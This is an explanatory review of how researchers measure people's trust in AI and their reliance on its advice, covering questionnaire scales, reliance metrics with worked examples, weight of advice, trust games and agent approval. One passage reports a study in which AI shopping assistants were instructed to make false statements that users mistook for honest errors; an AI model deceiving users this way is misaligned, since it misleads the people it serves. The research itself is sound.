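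A stronger argument for separate trust and distrust scores is that some people know too little to trust *or* distrust a system. For example, a newcomer to chatbots might give every item a 2, while an experienced user who has seen a chatbot do both very well and very badly might average about 4.6 on the trust items and 5.6 on the distrust items. If the researcher reverses the distrust items and averages all twelve, both people score 3.7. But the newcomer needs information about the chatbot, while the experienced user may need a better chatbot. Reporting two scores preserves this difference whatever the cause of the second factor, and it adds no questions. Yet Ueno and colleagues also estimate that only 6 per cent of papers on human-AI interaction measure distrust.

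### The three-item short form

Twelve items are too many to track trust through a session, because participants have to interrupt the task to answer them. McGrath, Lack and colleagues therefore tested the full scale and derived a short form from it in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025).

In the first two studies, with 270 people each, participants read a short story about using an AI system. In one story, an assistant helped people choose a phone plan. The first study varied the assistant's performance by saying it had previously recommended either a good plan or one with poor reception and too little data. The second varied its integrity by saying it had either ranked plans by quality or put plans from paying sponsors at the top without saying so. The other stories involved a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app and a flight booking app. In every case, participants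 trusted the better system much more, by about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

McGrath and colleagues also found two factors and likewise say that the wording might be responsible. Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, they still consider a single score acceptable, because the whole scale has high internal consistency (alpha). This argument is weak, since alpha can be high even when there are two factors.

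The short form has three items, on which participants rate how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. All three are positive, so the short form doesn't measure distrust separately. Its alpha was 0.97, which implies that the items correlate at about 0.92 on average. Participants are therefore answering almost the same question three times, which helps to cancel out random slips but adds little information about why they trust the assistant.

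In two further studies of about 180 people each, the short form distinguished good from bad assistants at least as well as the full scale. It did so even when only the assistant's integrity varied, although none of its items mentions integrity. People who read about hidden sponsorship presumably rated the assistant lower on everything. A designer who saw the score fall could not tell from it whether users doubted the assistant's competence or its motives.

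Scores on the two versions are also not interchangeable. The assistant that had performed badly averaged 2.66 on the short form and 3.45 on the full scale.

McGrath and colleagues report that both versions predict people's intention to rely on AI. They measured intention in the same survey, shortly after the trust items, by having participants rate statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". With the short form, trust and the other variables in the model accounted for 85 and 88 per cent of the variance in intentions. This shows that people who say they trust an imaginary assistant also say they would follow it. Participants never had to decide whether to follow actual advice, and the researchers recommend studies of actual behaviour.

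The close match also has less interesting explanations. The three items were chosen partly because they correlated strongly with intention in the first two studies, so a strong correlation in the next two is unsurprising. And if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, as Mayer and colleagues define it, the intention items come close to measuring trust themselves, and the study compares two measures of nearly the same thing.

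### Common faults in practice

Many researchers don't use an established scale. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues, identified 30 separate scales. According to McGrath and colleagues, the review also found that researchers most often made up their own measures, many with only one item. A single item is quick, and it may be the only practical choice when a researcher asks after every trial. But its internal consistency can't be checked, and one misreading affects the whole score. If every team writes its own item, differences between their results may also come from the wording.

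Researchers who choose an established scale often change it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate by Vereschak and colleagues that more than half of publications modify the original items, and add that researchers rarely test the new version. Even replacing "system" with "artificial intelligence" may affect the answers, because people judge the same technology differently depending on what it is called. Scharowski and colleagues made similar replacements, as did McGrath and colleagues, but both groups then tested the reworded scale.

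Another fault is to count judgements of trustworthiness as trust. "The system is reliable" describes the system, while "I am wary of the system" describes the participant's attitude. Seven of the twelve Jian items describe the system, so the scale largely measures perceived trustworthiness. *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (Akyurt, 2026) sorted 263 items from 63 recent studies into performance, benevolence, integrity and overall trust. The first three are grounds for trust, not trust itself. The man with the bad back might rate the chatbot as reliable and competent but still feel uneasy about taking the painkiller, and a scale made up only of items about the system would miss his unease.

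A clear definition would help researchers avoid this mistake, but many papers don't give one. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 journal articles that used questionnaires with several items. Thirteen did not clearly define trust, and three measured trustworthiness or perceived trustworthiness. The problem is probably worse across the field, because the review excluded single-item measures and conference papers.

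Thirteen of the 45 articles started from Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust between people, and some researchers also borrow questionnaires about people. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* lists questionnaires used in studies of people and AI. One was written to measure employees' trust in management. Another was written to measure the credibility of celebrities in advertisements, and it has scales from "Honest" to "Dishonest" and from "Sexy" to "Not sexy".

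There are reasons to borrow items from questionnaires about trust between people. Jian and colleagues found that people associate much the same words with trust in humans and trust in machines. Aquilino and colleagues suggest that emotional aspects of trust, such as feeling cared for, may matter more when a system seems human, as many chatbots do. However, McGrath and colleagues found that people's tendency to trust other people was mostly unrelated to their trust in the AI systems they read about, while their tendency to trust machines was more often related to it. Participants may also interpret an item differently when it is about a machine. For example, someone who rates a chatbot as "sincere" may mean that it doesn't deceive users, or just that it has a warm tone.

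When people and AI work together, an item also has to specify whom or what it is about. In the experiment reported in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser, in some cases with AI support. They answered separate questions about their trust in the adviser, the AI and the two as a team. The adviser's mistakes lowered trust in the adviser, but trust in the AI did not rise when it corrected them. A single question about "the system" would not have shown this difference.

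### What a score can establish

A sound questionnaire can show that one group reports more trust than another, or that a group's reported trust changed after an update. If the researcher also controls how good the system is, it can show whether trust responds to a real improvement or to a more polished interface. It can also measure trust in people who never face a decision that would reveal it, such as those who have only read about a product.

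A questionnaire score can't show by itself whether people trust a system too much or too little, because no point on the scale corresponds to a particular error rate. The chatbot in the video experiment answered every question correctly but received a trust score of only 4.57, just above the midpoint of 4. That may be too low for a chatbot that made no mistakes, or reasonable for one that had only answered trivial questions. To decide, a researcher would need to know how well the chatbot performs on the tasks people would give it.

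A trust score also doesn't measure how well people use AI. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) treats such scores as descriptions of beliefs, which give no direct evidence that someone can do a task correctly. Verí also pooled three studies, all from one research programme, that compared people's ratings of their own AI knowledge with their test results, and found a correlation of about 0.06. If the man with the bad back gives the chatbot a 6 out of 7, its maker learns that he feels confident in it, but not whether he would notice a wrong answer about his medicines.

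## How is reliance measured from behaviour?

Researchers record what people do with an AI's answers, usually in a two-step advice task, to find out whether they would notice a wrong answer. They then summarise the results in one or two numbers. The choice of measure can change whether the same decisions look sensible or careless.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a woman judges 100 combinations of medicines as "safe" or "unsafe". On her own she is right in 60 cases, and the AI is right in 80:

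| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 48 | 12 |
| Person wrong at first | 32 | 8 |

There are only two possible answers, so she and the AI agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. This happens in 56 cases, and she keeps her answer in all of them. In the 44 cases where they disagree, she switches to the AI's answer in 24 of the 32 where only the AI is right and in 9 of the 12 where only she is right. Her final answer is therefore right in 75 cases: 48 where both were right, 24 where she switched to the right answer, and 3 where she kept it.

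| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the AI's / all cases | 89/100 = 89% |
| Switch rate | switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements | 33/44 = 75% |
| Over-reliance | wrong AI answers accepted / wrong AI answers | 17/20 = 85% |
| Under-reliance | right AI answers rejected / right AI answers | 8/80 = 10% |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to right advice / cases where only the AI was right at first | 24/32 = 0.75 |
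| Relative self-reliance | own right answers kept / cases where only the person was right at first | 3/12 = 0.25 |

Neither the agreement rate nor the switch rate depends on which answers are correct. Her agreement rate is high partly because she already agreed with the AI in 56 cases, where the advice changed nothing. The switch rate leaves those cases out, but someone who switched to 33 answers at random would have the same switch rate as someone who chose them carefully.

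Over-reliance and under-reliance do take the correct answer into account. However, 8 of the 17 wrong answers she accepted in the example were mistakes she had already made herself. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers who collect a first answer often count over-reliance only when someone abandons a right answer for a wrong one. She did this in 9 of the 12 cases where she could have, or 75 per cent. Some researchers divide the same 9 cases by all 44 disagreements, which gives 20 per cent. Her over-reliance can therefore be 85, 75 or 20 per cent, depending on the measure, so readers comparing two studies have to check what each study divided by.

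### Accuracy without discernment

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both use only the cases where the person and the AI disagree at first. Each runs from 0 to 1, and someone who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

The two numbers also show whether a person can tell good advice from bad. If she keeps a quarter of her right answers when the advice is wrong, she switches in the other three quarters. The gap between her switch rates for right and wrong advice is:

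discernment = relative AI reliance − (1 − relative self-reliance)

In the example this is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, because she switched equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. She could have expected the same result by switching at random in three quarters of the disagreements. Her accuracy still rose from 60 to 75 per cent, because the AI was right in 32 of the 44 disagreements, so even random switching would correct more answers than it spoiled. If she had switched every time, her accuracy would have been 80 per cent.

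In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, participants classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Among the 100 people who saw no explanations, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72. This means they switched to right advice in 30 per cent of cases and to wrong advice in 28 per cent, so they mostly kept their own answers whatever the AI advised. The researchers took the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants rejected right advice almost as often.

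The other 99 participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. They switched in 39 per cent of cases when the advice was right and 31 per cent when it was wrong. The gap between these rates was about 7 points larger than in the group without explanations. This is weak evidence of better discernment, because the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 6 points on that difference if the rates vary independently.

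A change that makes people switch to the AI's advice more often, whether or not the advice is right, will raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this pattern with example-based explanations. A single score for appropriate reliance doesn't show this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), such a score rose by 2 to 4 percentage points with explanations, but there was no evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

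These measures require people to give an answer before they see the AI's advice, which changes the task. Someone who has already committed to an answer may think harder about the advice, or may cling to that answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this kept relative AI reliance low in their experiment. They suggest predicting each person's first answer from data on people who worked without AI, although the prediction will sometimes be wrong.

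### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers also disagree about which decisions count as appropriate. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found three views. Ten studies used what they call the traditional view, comparing only the advice and the final answer. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' "appropriateness" view. The other two used Cabitza and colleagues' "dominance" view, considering whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the person.

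Here is how each view classifies the 100 cases in the example:

| First answer, advice, final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 48 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | 24 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
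| Right, wrong, wrong | 9 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | 3 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 8 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

On the traditional view, she relied appropriately in 48 + 24 + 3 = 75 cases. That equals her final accuracy, as it always does when there are two possible answers and one is right, so the measure adds no information beyond accuracy in such a task. The dominance view keeps all the cases and separates help from harm, but its labels are confusing. Its term for a switch from a wrong answer to a right one is "beneficial over-reliance", while most researchers use "over-reliance" only for mistakes.

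Twenty of the 22 studies behind these three views used lay participants, usually recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. Relative self-reliance depends on being right when the AI is wrong, so a radiologist reading scans may score differently from an online worker guessing whether a hotel review is fake. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies look at one-off decisions, although people may rely on a system differently after using it for a while.

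### Poor judgement or the wrong amount of reliance?

The woman in the example scores 75 and the AI scores 80, so she would have done better by relying on it more. Yet her over-reliance is 85 per cent, which suggests she should rely on it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance produces this contradiction because it mixes the problem of following the AI too often or too rarely overall with the problem of following it in the wrong cases.

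They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, which is the switch rate. To judge it, they imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and who knows how likely each answer is to be right. Four scores then matter:

| Score | What it represents | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always following whichever of the two is better overall | 80 |
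| Benchmark | Choosing the better answer in every case | 92 |
| Best score at the person's switch rate | Switching as often as she does, but in the best cases | 91 |
| Observed score | What she achieved | 75 |

The benchmark is 92 because at least one of the two is right in 92 cases. To reach it, the rational decision-maker would switch in 32 of the 44 disagreements. The woman switches in 33. Even with perfect judgement, that one extra switch would cost a point, so her *reliance loss* is 92 − 91 = 1 point. Her *discrimination loss*, from following the AI in the wrong cases, is 91 − 75 = 16 points. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the 12 points between the baseline and the benchmark, so that they can compare experiments.)

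This diagnosis assumes that something in each case reveals who is right. If nothing does, the rational decision-maker would always follow the AI, because it is right in most disagreements, and the benchmark would fall to 80. Anyone who switched three quarters of the time would expect to score 75, so the woman's loss would be 5 points, all from relying on the AI too little. The same 100 decisions therefore show either poor judgement or too little reliance, depending on how much a careful person could have learned from the cases.

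Researchers have to estimate this, which is difficult when no two cases are alike. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating every pattern in the data as knowable. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and test whether patterns in one part of the data hold in another. A large gap between the two limits would make the diagnosis inconclusive.

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three published experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Combining the participants' judgments with the AI's could hardly have beaten the AI alone, whatever explanation people saw. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed the part of Bansal and colleagues' study that used questions from a law school admission test. Participants relied on the AI slightly too much, but this reduced their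 performance only a little. Most of their loss came from accepting its advice in the wrong cases. These users needed information about where the AI tends to fail, and simply making them more sceptical would not have helped much.

In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. They did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no. So a measure of reliance can also depend on the form of the answer, even when the cases and the advice stay the same.

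### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, a person can move part of the way towards the AI. Researchers then often use *weight of advice* (WoA), which is the share of the distance that she moves:

WoA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 50 per cent, and revises hers to 35. She has moved 15 of the 30 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so her weight of advice (WoA) is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. A negative value would mean that she had moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 that she had gone past it. In a task with two possible answers, WoA can only be 0 or 1, and its average over the cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI is the switch rate.

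A final estimate close to the AI's does not by itself show that the AI influenced the person. As Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out, the person's initial estimate may already have been close. Weight of advice (WoA) distinguishes this case from a large revision towards the AI's estimate, but it does not measure whether the revision was wise.

How much weight people should give advice (WoA) depends on how good the adviser is. According to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), if people combine estimates according to how precise they think each one is, then WoA / (1 − WoA) is how precise they think the AI is relative to themselves. A WoA of 0.5 means they think the AI is as precise as they are, and 0.75 means they think it is three times as precise. People typically move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, which would be too little for an AI that is much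 better than they are and too much for an AI whose answers are guesses.

The formula can also give extreme values, or none, when the advice is close or equal to the first estimate. Someone who starts at 49, sees advice of 50 and ends at 53 has a WoA of 4, and someone who starts at exactly 50 has no WoA, because the formula would divide by zero. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) drops cases where the advice and the first estimate nearly match, which would exclude the person who moved from 49 to 53. Many studies cap values at 1, so that person would count as 1. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) caps them at 5, so the person would still count as 4.

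Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

relative reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This avoids extreme values but doesn't show whether the final estimate falls short of the advice or goes past it. If the pathologist starts at 20 and the advice is 50, she gets 0.67 whether she ends at 40 or 80. Her WoA would be 0.67 at 40 and 2 at 80.

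Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI two weeks later. The AI's estimates influenced the experts' final estimates almost as much as their own earlier ones did, and the AI's influence grew under time pressure.

The researchers also counted each estimate as right or wrong, depending on whether it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the level that a particular genetic test requires. In about 7 per cent of all the estimates made with AI, an expert had been right alone and then followed the AI to a wrong answer. This measure can be low even when someone often follows wrong advice. It would be only 9 per cent for the woman in the example, who abandoned her right answer in 9 of the 12 cases where the AI gave her wrong advice. Some of the 7 per cent may also be ordinary inconsistency, because experts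 can give a different answer after two weeks even without advice, and the study had no second round without AI for comparison.

### Trust games, delegation and unchecked approval

Economists measure trust with a game that involves no advice. In the *trust game*, which Berg and colleagues introduced in 1995, one player (the trustor) receives some money and decides how much to send to another (the trustee). The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to give back. *Towards Machines that Trust* (2023) sets out the general rules. If the trustor starts with *T* and sends a fraction *r*, the experimenter multiplies it by *K*, and the trustee returns a fraction *a*, then the trustor ends up with:

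T − rT + aKrT

Suppose a participant has $10 and sends $6 to the trustee, which the experimenter triples to $18. If the trustee returns half, the participant ends up with $4 + $9 = $13. If it returns nothing, she has only $4. Sending money pays off when *aK* is greater than 1, where *a* is the fraction the trustee returns and *K* is the multiplier. Here *K* is 3, so the trustee must return more than a third. The measure of trust is *r*, the fraction of her money that the participant sends.

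In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) used a trust game with a chatbot as the trustee. In their second experiment, 2,400 people in six countries talked to a chatbot that varied in how humanlike its manner was. A more humanlike design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another.

The game meets Lee and See's condition that the person must be vulnerable, since she can lose real money. But the amount she sends also depends on how much she likes to gamble. And because a chatbot has no use for money, she may be guessing how the researchers programmed it. Even if she isn't, the game mainly tests whether she expects the chatbot to be generous. The man with the bad back needs to know whether the chatbot is right about his medicines, and someone could think it generous and still doubt what it says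 about them.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or sending email, require other measures because a person may hand over a task before there is an answer to judge, whereas with advice she sees the answer before deciding whether to use it. Researchers can record the *delegation rate*, the share of tasks she gives the agent when she could do them herself. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants made a similar choice when they decided in advance whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Researchers can tell from a delegation rate whether reliance is appropriate only if they compare it with how well the person and the agent each do the task.

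Many agents ask for permission before they act, which gives researchers a second decision to observe:

unchecked approval = approvals given without opening the details / all approvals

Suppose an agent asks a user to approve 40 bookings, and the researchers have put the wrong date on five of them. She opens the details of four bookings, finds one wrong date and rejects that booking. She approves the other 39, including four with wrong dates. Of these 39 approvals, 36 (92 per cent) are unchecked.

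The second figure is more informative. Approving without checking can be sensible when the agent is rarely wrong and its mistakes are easy to undo, but the planted errors show the mistakes that this lets through. A log of clicks records only that she opened the details, but she may not have read them.

### Willingness to say "I don't know"

Most of these measures assume that people must give an answer. In real life they can often decline, and declining may be the best choice when the question is about medicines. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on how AI affects whether people decline to answer.

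Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some participants had no AI. Others could ask a language model or, in the last experiment, saw its answer automatically. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong. In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer.

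The table shows how often people declined to answer:

| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In experiments 2 to 4, when no money was at stake, people without AI were right 27.5 per cent of the time and people with AI 9.2 per cent. Some people with AI must therefore have given a wrong answer to a question they could have answered correctly by themselves.

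People with AI were also more confident. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People who wrote "I don't know" presumably reported little confidence, which lowered the average for the group without AI. But even if all of them had reported zero, the average for that group's other answers would have been only about 36.

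People were more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice less often, gave more right answers and, in the third experiment, declined more often. AI still had a large effect. Going by the figures from the third experiment, people with money at stake lost about half a cent per question without AI and 6 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was wrong. But participants had no way of knowing it was wrong. Someone who has mostly received good answers from chatbots might reasonably expect another one, which would make answering more sensible than declining. The experiments show that people did not recognise a type of question on which the AI fails, but not that people with a good adviser would be wrong to decline less often. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect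 is as large when the AI is usually right.

Their measure does capture a kind of harm that relative self-reliance misses. If someone starts with "I don't know" and ends with a wrong answer from the AI, relative self-reliance doesn't count the case, because she had no right answer to abandon. But the man with the bad back would be safer if he didn't know and asked a pharmacist than if he were confident in a wrong answer.

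### When the AI is nearly always right

Relative self-reliance depends on cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right. Suppose the AI in the worked example is right 98 per cent of the time, and the woman is still right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the AI. Only 1.2 of every 100 questions would then be such cases. Most participants in a 20-question session would have none, so researchers could not calculate their relative self-reliance.

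Researchers can get round this by showing people more of the AI's errors than they would normally see. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86 per cent accurate, but they chose reviews so that it was wrong half the time. In the group without explanations, accuracy fell slightly after the advice, from 55.5 to 53.9 per cent. If the AI had performed at its true accuracy, and these people had switched answers at the same rates and made their errors independently of it, they would have scored about 65 per cent. That is better than they did without advice, but still far below the AI's 86. A claim that people and AI do better or worse together than apart can therefore depend on how the researchers selected the cases.

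A very accurate AI also makes it hard to define appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Provided she keeps her answer whenever they agree, she beats the AI when:

relative self-reliance × cases where only she is right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases where only the AI is right

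In the original example, the left side is 0.25 × 12 = 3 and the right side is 0.25 × 32 = 8, so she ends up 5 points below the AI. If the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, only she is right in 1.2 cases and only the AI is right in 39.2. To match the AI, she would have to accept about 97 per cent of the correct advice she first disagreed with, even if she caught every error she could. Someone who accepted all the advice would score 98 per cent. However, that person would have an over-reliance of 100 per cent and a relative self-reliance of zero, and their reliance would not be appropriate by Schemmer and colleagues' definition.

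Whether that matters depends on how much harm the errors do. If all errors are equally bad, accepting everything is a good strategy, and the alarming over-reliance figure is misleading. If one of the two wrong answers could put someone in hospital, catching it may justify a few unnecessary calls to a pharmacist. Guo and colleagues' framework can account for this because it scores decisions by their payoff, but the researchers have to decide how much worse a hospital stay is than a night of pain.

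### When no answer is correct

Researchers can calculate accuracy, over-reliance and relative self-reliance only when they know the right answer. Many requests to chatbots don't have one, such as a request for advice on whether to leave a job or for a wedding speech. Researchers can still measure agreement, switching and weight of advice for some of these requests, but these measures only show how much people follow the AI.

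When a question has no single correct answer, researchers can sometimes still check part of the answer. For example, a chatbot's report on back pain may contain a false statement about a drug, and researchers can count how many participants repeat it in their own summaries. For personal and moral questions, they can look at which adviser people prefer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies how people choose between AI advisers that differ in whether their recommendations and their reasons match the person's own. These choices show what attracts people to an adviser, but preferring one that agrees with them counts as over-reliance only if researchers have another reason to think the advice is bad.

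Researchers can also randomly assign two groups to receive opposite advice. If 70 per cent of people choose to leave the job when the AI recommends leaving, and 40 per cent when it recommends staying, its advice has moved the result by 30 percentage points. This measures influence without needing a correct answer. If the same AI readily gives either recommendation for the same situation, that influence is also a reason to worry about how easily people follow its advice.

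## How closely does stated trust match reliance?

Some researchers measure trust and reliance in the same people to check whether those who report more trust also follow more advice. If the two match closely, a company could use a questionnaire instead of watching how people use its product. Patton and Wickens reviewed such studies of automation and found that the correlation between trust and reliance was quite low on average.

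### An average correlation of about 0.15

The dissertation behind that review, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), lists 25 correlations from ten papers. Each correlation is between participants' ratings of their trust in an automated aid and records of how often they used it or agreed with it. They range from −0.23 to 0.71. Patton gives their average as 0.15 in the results and 0.13 in the discussion. At 0.15, trust accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance.

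Patton describes 0.15 as a weighted average, but it is the unweighted average of all 25 correlations. Weighting them by the number of participants gives 0.165, which hardly changes the conclusion. Small samples widen the range, however. The highest correlation comes from only six people, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.24 and 0.97. The lowest comes from 18 people. Without the ten correlations from samples of fewer than 30 people, the range narrows to between −0.22 and 0.45, while the average stays at 0.15.

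The correlations are also not independent. Chien and colleagues supplied five of them, which account for half the weight in the average. Two come from 360 people, and three come from groups of 120 that are probably the same people divided up. Patton also notes that one paper gives a figure for a significant correlation but not for a nonsignificant one, an omission that may have raised the average slightly.

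Two of the papers separate people's responses to an aid's alarms from their responses to its silence. In these papers, people who trusted the aid more were slightly more likely to carry on while it was silent (four correlations, from 0.13 to 0.20), but no more likely to act on its alarms (four correlations, from −0.22 to −0.03). Perhaps people act even on alarms they doubt, because ignoring a real danger could do so much harm. Other papers found positive correlations for alarms as well, so the pattern may not be general.

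### Trusting people and trusting moments

Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that changed an aid's reliability, and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. (In the dissertation, Patton had found that both rose, but too few papers reported the figures needed to compare them.) This ratio is rough because it depends on how one compares points on a rating scale with percentages of advice followed. Still, a company that improves its chatbot and sees trust rise should probably expect a smaller change in how much people rely on it.

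Trust and reliance can rise together even when the correlation between them is low, because the correlation compares different people who use the same system. Suppose Anna gives a drug-checking program a trust rating of 5 and follows 50 per cent of its advice, while Ben gives it a 3 and follows 60 per cent. After an upgrade, Anna gives it a 6 and follows 60 per cent, and Ben gives it a 4 and follows 70 per cent. Both now trust the program more and rely on it more. But Ben trusts it less than Anna and relies on it more, both before and after the upgrade, so the correlation between people is negative each time.

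In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants' ratings of the assistants also mostly tracked how much they relied on them. When participants received feedback, they rated helpful assistants as more reliable and more persuasive than assistants that were unhelpful or only sometimes helpful, and estimated that the helpful ones made fewer false statements.

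Participants were worse at judging why an assistant was wrong. Even those who had learned when to rely on it were unsure whether its false statements were honest mistakes or came from malicious instructions. The false statements always came from the assistant's instructions. In Lee and See's terms, people learned about the system's performance but not its purpose. Someone who has learned to ignore a shopping assistant's bad advice may therefore still think it is trying to help.

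### Trust before each decision

To find out whether people rely on a system more at moments when they trust it more, researchers have to measure trust repeatedly. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) did this in a two-step task with advice from a simulated AI. Sixty people answered school science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the participant did on the next problem.

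Trust predicted behaviour much better in this experiment. The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from about 0.80 to 0.95 across its three versions. Where doctors had first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent when it was higher.

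These correlations are not comparable with Patton's 0.15. Srinivasan and Thomason calculated the switch rate for each trust rating, then correlated the ratings with those rates. Averaging many decisions removes most of the variation between them. Suppose the switch rate rises steadily from 30 per cent at a trust rating of 0 to 70 per cent at a rating of 10, with equally many decisions at each rating. The correlation between the eleven ratings and their switch rates is then 1, but the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only 0.25, because people at every level of trust sometimes switch and sometimes don't.

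The researchers also pooled decisions from different people. A participant who knows little about science may trust the AI more throughout the experiment and also switch more often, even if her behaviour doesn't change when her trust rises or falls. Researchers could separate differences between people from changes in one person's trust by comparing each person's decisions with her own average.

In the same study, Srinivasan and Thomason tried several methods of estimating trust from behaviour, some based on simple rules and others on machine learning. None could accurately identify moments of high or low trust from features of the interaction alone. This is a good reason not to expect behaviour to reveal trust, because a computer program could estimate trust from behaviour if people's behaviour followed their trust closely.

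### Adapting explanations to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason then used the trust ratings to decide when the AI should explain itself. When a participant's trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons in favour of its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong.

Across the three versions of the experiment, showing people supporting reasons when their trust was low reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31 per cent and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10 to 19 per cent. Showing them reasons for doubt when their trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent and improved accuracy by 8 to 20 per cent. Giving supporting reasons every time did not bring similar benefits and made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate. The researchers suspect that people who always saw these reasons saw too many misleading ones and stopped trusting explanations.

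In these comparisons, the group that received explanations and the group that didn't may have reached low trust at different moments and after different mistakes, because an explanation can change how much a person trusts the AI later. This difference may account for part of the improvement at those moments. When the researchers counted every initial disagreement, whatever the level of trust, they still generally saw improvements, though smaller ones.

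They also tried slowing people down. Making participants wait ten seconds before they could give their final answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high, which suggests that high trust leads to mistakes partly because people decide too quickly. When trust was low, a ten-second message saying the AI was "thinking" did little to help. The AI did no extra thinking during that time.

### A correlation of 0.425, with a puzzle

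The clearest recent evidence linking individuals' stated trust to their reliance comes from a study of fact-checking. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) presented 208 people with eight claims, such as that a satanic-themed hotel was opening in Texas. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict and its level of certainty, and two groups also saw an explanation. Everyone could open two pieces of evidence before deciding whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. At the end of the study, they filled in a trust questionnaire.

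The correlation between trust and use of the AI's verdicts was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in use. With 208 people, the true correlation probably lies between 0.31 and 0.53.

But the paper also reports that the correlation was negative in each of the three groups (−0.35 with explanations of the AI's uncertainty, −0.17 with explanations of its verdict, and −0.35 with no explanation). A correlation can be negative within every group but positive across the whole sample when the groups differ greatly. For example, one group might trust the AI far more than the others and also use it far more.

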